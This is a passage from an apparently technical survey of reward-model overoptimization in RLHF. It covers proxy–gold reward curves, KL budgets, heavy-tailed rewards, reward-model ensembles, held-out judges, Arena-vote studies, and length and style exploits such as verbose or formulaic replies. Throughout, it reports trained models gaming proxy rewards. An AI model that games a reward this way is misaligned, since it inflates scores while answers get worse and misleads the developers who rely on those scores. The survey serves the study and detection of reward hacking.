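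| $\lambda$ | Share of wrong answers | Margin (proxy) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 0.99 | −1.04 |

The margin rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks and then drops below the base model's. Yet this reward model ranks only about 2% of random pairs of base-model answers in the wrong order, so it would look excellent on a held-out test.

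*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves by construction that a straight-line model can fit past data with arbitrarily small error and still recommend the top of the range, where the actual outcome is zero. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a reward model's errors do the most damage among high-scoring responses. A reward model that is inaccurate there can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

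Measuring the margin on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, since the same reward model will make the same kinds of mistakes on them. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts does correct a different bias, which comes from choosing the best of several noisy measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of this second bias as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$, where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects true differences, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those gains and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For example, if a developer picks the best of eight checkpoints whose measured margins have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half the variance is independent noise, the winner's margin is too high by about 0.07.

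### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every point of a training run, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labeled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies with best-of-n and PPO. Since the gold model can score any response, they could track both gold and proxy rewards throughout optimization. They set the average reward of the initial policy, an SFT checkpoint, to zero, so every score in their plots is a margin over that checkpoint.

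With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, and the RL form can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

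Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak gold reward for best-of-n at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. The gold reward falls back to the SFT checkpoint's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For RL, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gold reward returns to the SFT level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The proxy reward meanwhile kept rising, eventually about in proportion to $d$.

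Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to independent noise, as in the two-thirds example, and most of the $\beta$ term to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

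### What the experiment implies for reading a margin

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods were much more alike. RL started with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

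If two methods used the same reward model, similar margins therefore suggest roughly similar true gains, even when the KL divergences are far apart. But the shared curve rises and then falls, and the margin doesn't show which side of the peak a model is on. Finding the peak requires some gold judgments. The peak also moves with the size and training data of the reward model, so a margin that comes before the peak under one reward model may be well past it under another.

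A KL penalty can mislead in a similar way. In these experiments, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward. The penalized run would look closer to the frontier on a plot of margin against KL, but its answers were no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

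The gold model stands in for people, but it shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may agree more than a reward model and a person would. The design also can't detect cases where human labelers prefer an answer that only appears to be right.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gold gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$.

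Their theory treats post-training as a selection problem. The gold rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy receives the results of $M$ pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and then picks a response that suits the prompt. Two separate limits apply to the policy's gain.

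The KL budget limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, by the same argument as Mroueh's square-root bound. The limit from the data starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best it can hope for is the top response among those that were compared and that suit the prompt. Let $Z$ be that response's reward above the mean, or zero if none is above the mean. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any $t>0$,

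$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le 1+2pM\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2).$$

The right-hand side is at most $(1+2pM)\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$. The left-hand side is at least $\exp(t\,\mathbb{E}[Z])$, because the exponential function is convex. Taking logs and dividing by $t$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits.

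Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the upper limit. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses at most $M$ comparisons and ranks the responses completely. Picking the best response that suits the prompt gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. When $M$ is large, this is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit, because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$. Random label errors change the constants but not the form.

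Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain grows very slowly with more data. If every response suits every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$, and 300,000 allow at most $5.2\sigma$, a third more. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. With a larger budget, the margin can keep rising, but the data can't support any more true gain.

The theorem describes a ceiling but doesn't explain why gold reward falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so the proxy and gold gains are equal on average. That equality isn't guaranteed for a real reward model. The proof's model of generalization is also crude. It treats a comparison as informative only about the two responses compared, whereas a real reward model learns features that apply to responses it has never seen.

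The experiment therefore matters more than the proof. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using 300 pairs from each prompt. They then ran best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$ on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gain in gold reward.

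For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. Across the three proxy sizes, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels, for both best-of-n and an exponential tilt, and 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy labels.

This is strong evidence for slow growth, but weaker evidence for the square root. Over this range, a line in $\log M$ fitted the 0.6B results almost as well (0.990), and slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Each added block of comparisons also brought new prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The gains are also peaks, which Aouad and colleagues located with the gold model. A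 developer with only the proxy wouldn't know where to stop and could end up with a smaller gain.

### How a weaker KL penalty magnifies errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues extended their analysis of the frontier to imperfect rewards. Let $\pi^*$ be the tilt that training would reach with the gold reward $q$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the one it reaches with the proxy $q+e$. Because $\exp((q+e)/\lambda)=\exp(q/\lambda)\exp(e/\lambda)$,

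$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\frac{\exp(e(x,y)/\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\exp(e/\lambda)]}.$$

The model trained on the proxy is the ideal model with a second tilt toward responses the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the response's relative probability is 1.6 times what it should be at $\lambda=1$ and 148 times what it should be at $\lambda=0.1$. In the invented example, the error of 4 on wrong answers multiplies their relative probability by 55 at $\lambda=1$ and by 8.9 million at $\lambda=0.25$.

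Applying the covariance identity to this second tilt gives the loss in gold reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[q]=-\text{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(q,\ \frac{\exp(e/\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\exp(e/\lambda)]}\right).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write this as a covariance under the base model and conclude that the impact of proxy errors grows exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks. This holds for the errors' effect on the tilt, but not always for the loss in gold reward. If the errors are independent of quality, the covariance is zero and the model loses no gold reward at that $\lambda$. With the earlier variances of 1 and 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, tilting by either the gold or the proxy reward raises quality by 1 unit. The proxy-trained model has a margin of 1.5 and diverges from the base model by 0.75 nats instead of 0.50, so the errors add divergence and inflate the margin without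 making the answers worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that the extra tilt depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies with true acceptability.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most the product of the gold reward's standard deviation, the proxy's root-mean-square error on base-model responses, and a constant that depends on $\lambda$. In the invented example, the root-mean-square error is 0.4 in every row of the table, yet the outcome ranges from mild inflation at $\lambda=2$ to collapse at $\lambda=0.25$. A small average error on base-model responses is therefore reassuring only if training also stays close to the base model.

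### Averaging several reward models

One way to reduce reward-model errors is to train several models and average their scores. Suppose each model's score is the gold reward plus an independent error that averages zero over training runs. The average of $n$ models then has a typical error $1/\sqrt n$ times as large as a single model's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gold reward of a policy trained on the average approaches that of the ideal policy at the same rate. The benefit for an individual response can be larger, because the excess factor grows exponentially with the error. Averaging four models would typically reduce an error of 0.5 to 0.25, which at $\lambda=0.1$ lowers the excess factor from 148 to 12.

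The proof assumes that the reward models' errors cancel when averaged, but errors that all the models share don't cancel. If every reward model learned from the same annotators to add 0.5 to any answer with a list, the average of a hundred models also adds 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list systematic bias as a limitation. How much independently trained reward models disagree is an empirical question, covered in the next section.

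Results in practice are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) compared plain RL with an ensemble of three reward models that lowers the reward where its members disagree. The members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. The gold judge, either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, compared the trained models' answers with human-written ones. The last column shows the paper's own method, which is explained at the end of this section.

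| Task and policy | SFT checkpoint | Plain RL | Ensemble | Reweighted RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble beat plain RL on general instructions but did worse on summaries. For Pythia 1B it ended below the SFT checkpoint, even with larger ensemble members. The theorem concerns a plain average of unbiased models, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that a developer can't count on those conditions. Plain RL also lowered the win rates of both instruction-following models.

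### When a few extreme scores make the mean

The KL budget limits the margin only if extreme rewards are rare enough. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily large mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

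Suppose the base model produces a string with a reward of 1,000 once in a million responses. A policy that produces it once in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged, has a margin of 1.0. Its KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, whereas the same margin would require 0.5 nats if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the proof, the policy raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. As $t$ grows, the mean rises by at least about $c$, but the divergence shrinks to zero because the policy changes so few responses. If the high scores are errors, the margin is large but users notice no difference except one strange answer in a thousand.

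Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Current reward models seem to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the reward model would overrate. The best one they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only 0.02. A better search might find strings that raise the mean by more.

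Light tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, and that the responses the proxy overrates most tend to be bad. This fits the covariance formula, in which only such errors reduce the gold reward.

Later work on heavy-tailed rewards has had to produce the heavy tails artificially. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the responses but makes extreme scores dominate. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the gold reward no longer rose steadily with the proxy. It rose more steadily with penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which weight large probability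 ratios more heavily. Best-of-n would pick the same responses before and after the transformation, but its margin would be far larger after it. Zhang and colleagues show that this margin can grow as fast as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal-like tails and smaller for heavier ones. Capping rewards, as PAR does, prevents such margins but also discards real differences among very good answers.

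"Heavy-tailed" has a second meaning in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) calls a bounded reward heavy-tailed on a prompt if many responses score close to the maximum. Its method estimates tail heaviness from the sampled scores and selects responses more cautiously when the tail is heavy.

### Tracking agreement during training

Developers can watch for overoptimization by periodically checking how well the proxy reward agrees with better judgments of the current model's responses. A small GRPO step of size $\eta$ raises the mean proxy reward by $\eta$ times the standard deviation of the proxy rewards. It changes the mean gold reward by $\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_q$, where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of gold rewards on the prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards. When $\rho$ reaches zero, further steps increase the margin without improving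 the answers.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use essentially this argument and measured the correlation during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. They used a proxy judge built from the same model as the one being trained, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. Agreement between proxy and expert fell during RL, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. With an unimproved proxy, the expert's scores rose at first and then declined within a few hundred steps. At the best checkpoint, this training achieved 8% of the gain from RL on the expert's own scores for stories, and 39% for research plans.

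Ono and colleagues saw the same decline with ordinary reward models. As Pythia 1B moved away from its SFT checkpoint, the proxy's accuracy on pairs of the model's own summaries fell toward chance (50%). Gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder comparisons, since a trained model's responses can become more alike, but that wouldn't explain the collapse in gold reward.

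In an extreme case, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward made of surface features such as citations, legal vocabulary and length. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between them stayed near zero and was often negative. The model's answers had grown by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

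New expert judgments can restore agreement, but the result depends on how the proxy learns from them. When Ye and Benton put the expert's feedback into the proxy's prompt as grading rules or examples, the models achieved at most about 35% of the possible gain. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's full written gradings every few hundred steps achieved 80% to 100%. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores regained its agreement after each update but lost it again within 200 steps. The written reasons apparently taught the proxy something about quality that still applied after the policy had changed. These results come from two tasks with one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model. The expert's scores also sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive, and measuring the correlation well took on the order of a thousand graded responses.

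The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of what repeated updates are worth. If developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each, every stage gains $\frac dk\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\big)$, for a total of

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Using four stages instead of one would add $1.39\,\beta d$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive. This estimate does not correct for the noise that already lowers $\alpha$.

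Ono and colleagues instead keep the reward model and change how training uses it. For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response to the other side of its group's average. Responses that need only a tiny change get little or even negative weight in the update. With this reweighting, the proxy's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the Pythia model's win rate on summaries rose from 21% to 60%. The gain was small for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, where plain RL already reached 90%. The method failed when the KL penalty was very weak, and the team used the gold judge to choose settings for every method.

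Agreement between reward and accuracy doesn't always fall during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose scores are calibrated probabilities that an answer is correct. Over 100 steps and 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. However, the run was short, and every question had an answer key to check the judge against. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which gave the model little to learn from and few chances to exploit the judge.

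## Do other reward models and people agree with the margin?

Other reward models and people only partly agree with the margin. Reward models not used in training usually show a smaller gain than the one that was, and people sometimes prefer the model with the smaller margin. Evaluators who doubt a margin normally rescore the responses with a different reward model or ask people to compare them. Either check works only if the second reward model or the human raters don't share the training reward model's errors.

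### When a second reward model is an independent check

Suppose training optimizes the score $r=q+e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. An evaluator then rescores the responses with another reward model, $r'=q+e'$. By the covariance identity, the margin under this held-out reward model is

$$\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,q)+\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e').$$

The first term is the true gain. The second is zero if the held-out model's errors are unrelated to anything training selected for. If both reward models overrate the same responses, training makes those responses more common, which inflates the held-out margin too.

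In the previous section's best-of-100 example, quality had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, so the margin was 3.07 and the true gain 2.05. If the held-out model's errors have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with the training model's errors, its margin is $3.07\,(1+0.5\rho)/1.5$.

| Correlation between errors | Training reward model's margin | Held-out margin | True gain |
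|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 3.07 | 2.87 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.05 |

As long as the errors aren't negatively correlated, the gap between the two margins is a minimum estimate of the inflation. If the margins are equal, either the original margin was accurate or the two reward models share all their errors, and the evaluator can't determine which from the scores. The two margins must also be measured on a common scale, such as standard deviations within prompts.

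Reward models can share errors because they learned from the same preference data or started from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the check. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then used one for RL and the other to measure the result. Both showed an improvement, but the gap between their scores grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that even this gap was too small, because both reward models started from models pretrained on the same data.

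### How far reward models disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining on models small enough to pretrain repeatedly. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million to 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

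The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 points) and the preferred reply 69.2% of the time on a helpfulness dataset (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of many responses. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time at every size. A winner scored highest under the reward model that picked it, lower under others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and lowest under those with different pretraining. The gap remained with larger reward models.

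RL increased the disagreement. Every 2,000 steps of training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between reward models with different pretraining. So reward models can agree on familiar data and still disagree about the trained model's responses, which determine the margin.

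Eisenstein and colleagues judged the trained policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the policies, and with a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on that data. Under both judges, policies trained on several reward models did better than policies trained on one. But under PaLM 2 there were more cases in which the win rate fell as the KL divergence grew, so the T5 judge's shared training data probably inflated the gains it measured.

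Averaging reward models helps only if their errors differ. On TL;DR, selecting responses with the average of five reward models that had different pretraining gave a 90% win rate over the SFT model. The win rate was 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 85.3% on average with a single reward model.

Even the reward models in the more varied group shared some errors. Policies trained on the group's average score wrote about half of their helpfulness replies as lists, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Their TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries optimized for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Training on any one of the group's reward models alone led to the same habits, so rescoring with another member would not have revealed them.

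### When the lower score belongs to the better model

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, with PPO against four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. Mean reward during training was lowest in the run with Starling-7B, which produced the best model, and highest in the run with Beaver-7B, which produced the worst. Annotators compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that the researchers had cleaned with GPT-4.

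| Reward model used in training | Its accuracy on the cleaned comparisons | Human wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

The training curves plot raw scores from four different scales together, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment is a good reason not to compare margins from different reward models, but it provides little evidence about comparing two policies scored by the same one.

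*Elephant in the Room* used Starling-34B as its automatic judge, which is from the same family as the winning reward model, Starling-7B. This would be a serious weakness if it were the only evidence, but GPT-4 and the annotators also ranked Starling-7B's policy first or tied for first on wins, with the fewest losses. Starling-34B also scored Pythia's policy higher than Starling-7B's on one of the three test sets.

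A newer experiment, reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, avoids the problem of scale. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways against the same reward model. One run used only the reward model's score. In the other, a language model inspected sample responses every five steps and wrote penalties for habits the reward model seemed to encourage. The table gives averages over late checkpoints. The outside benchmarks were MindEval for counseling and EQ-Bench for stories.

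| Task | Training reward | Reward-model score | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 |
| Clinical counseling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 |

Within each task, both runs started from the same model, so the run with the higher reward also had the larger margin. In both tasks, that run had the worse benchmark result. Its benchmark score peaked (at 3.69 for counseling and 58.9 for stories) and then declined while the reward kept rising, as in the proxy–gold curves of the previous section.

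The outside judges were language models rather than people, and the main judge for counseling, GLM 5.2, had also written the penalties. The penalized run's advantage could therefore have come from removing habits that GLM 5.2 in particular scores low. But when Kimi-K3 judged the same comparison, the penalized run still led by 4.05 to 3.59.

Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counseling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that illustrated the faults they had found. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against it again gained reward while its benchmark score fell, mostly through new habits. As in *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models with nearly the same test accuracy had different weaknesses.

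### Which measurements predict people's votes?

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. The best evidence on this gap from human judges is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark.

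Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each reward model, the top-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one in a DPO pair, and another response, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. This produced nine DPO models that differed only in the reward model used to choose their training pairs. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes comparing these models and a few models without this DPO training.

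| Reward model behind the training data | Arena Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
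| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine DPO models scored no higher than the instruction-tuned model they started from, and another scored only slightly higher. DPO on a reward model's own choices should normally raise that reward model's scores, so all nine probably had positive margins under their own reward models. The best model's lead of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting model, or log-odds of 0.22.

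Frick and colleagues then checked which tests of a reward model would have predicted these results. Accuracy on individual human votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Using a reward model's scores in its weakest categories instead of its average score raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

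These correlations are imprecise. With nine reward models, a 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category. In their published scores, accuracy over the whole vote dataset, without choosing a category, correlates at about 0.71. They used only DPO and one starting model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more reward models but used automatic benchmarks instead of people. In most of their test items, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, on topics such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For 113 reward models, they also measured best-of-16 performance on seven other benchmarks, with the reward model choosing among responses from an SFT model, Tülu 3 8B. The correlation between the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average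 best-of-16 scores was 0.87. The sample included both weak and strong reward models, and a wide range tends to produce a higher correlation than a comparison among nine leading models.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same SFT model against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies scored close to a DPO version of the model, which had improved from 54.1 to 60.3. Some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. They were built on a different post-trained model than the policy, or trained on different prompts.

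Distance from the starting model is one plausible reason for the contrast. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats away and returns only responses the SFT model wrote. PPO can move much further, to responses on which the reward model's accuracy is unknown.

Malik and colleagues recommend training a policy with a reward model from the same lineage, but an evaluator checking the result would want a judge with a different pretrained model and different preference data from that reward model.

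### From reward models to margins between policies

The correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 were calculated across reward models. In both studies, each reward model produced its own policy or selection, and the researchers tested whether better reward models led to better results. A margin comparison uses one reward model to score several policies, so the 0.77 doesn't measure how strongly policies' margins correlate with the votes they win.

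Frick and colleagues also ran a test closer to the reader's situation, in which each reward model ranked 20 well-known chat models, and compared these rankings with the one from human votes. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on individual votes of any reward model tested (56.6%), but its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human one. How well a reward model ranked the chat models had almost no correlation with how good a DPO model it produced. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the same work, that accuracy on single responses may matter more for training and rank correlation more for evaluation.

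An inaccurate judge can rank models well when its judgments are averaged over many prompts. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's on 65% of prompts, and a reward model agrees with them 57% of the time, regardless of which model wrote the better response. A's win rate under the reward model is then $0.65\times0.57+0.35\times0.43=52.1\%$. Over 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.5 points, so A's lead is clear, although much smaller than its lead under human preferences.

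This works only when the reward model's mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the response. If A writes longer answers and the reward model overrates length, more prompts only make the wrong result more precise. The 20 chat models also differed widely in quality, and developers had presumably trained few of them against the reward models in the test. A policy trained for thousands of steps to raise one reward model's score is harder to judge. So the ranking result is fairly good evidence for comparing policies with a held-out reward model, but weak evidence for comparing them with the one used in training.

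### Length, style and confident wording

Length is the easiest cause of inflation to measure. In the Chatbot Arena data, a rule that simply favors the longer response agreed with 59.8% of human votes, more than five of the 13 reward models did. Frick and colleagues also reported accuracy on the votes in which the shorter response won:

| Judge | All votes | Votes won by the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
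| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| Starling-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Favor the longer response | 59.8% | 6.1% |

Starling-34B, the judge in *Elephant in the Room*, did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response. If training makes a policy wordier, a margin from such a judge will probably be too high.

Asking people doesn't entirely solve this, since they also chose the longer response more often. Some of that is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. Nemotron's accuracy depended little on length, yet its DPO model got the lowest Arena Score of the nine. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on questions with verifiable answers predicted the scores as well as before. (People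 also disagree with one another about what makes a good answer, which the next section takes up.)

Other habits are harder to anticipate. In Baldo and colleagues' run with only the reward model, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect the repetition. In longer conversations, where the reward model scored up to four replies in context, the benchmark score still declined as the reward rose.

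Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to substance or presentation by giving it pairs of answers that differ in substance but match in length and format. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs. For about two-thirds of them, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer, so length can't explain a preference for them. The remaining pairs came from an existing test of off-topic and polished but wrong answers.

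Eight open reward models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. The averages hide much larger failures:

| Reward model | All test pairs | Pairs with caveats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0% | 74.3% |
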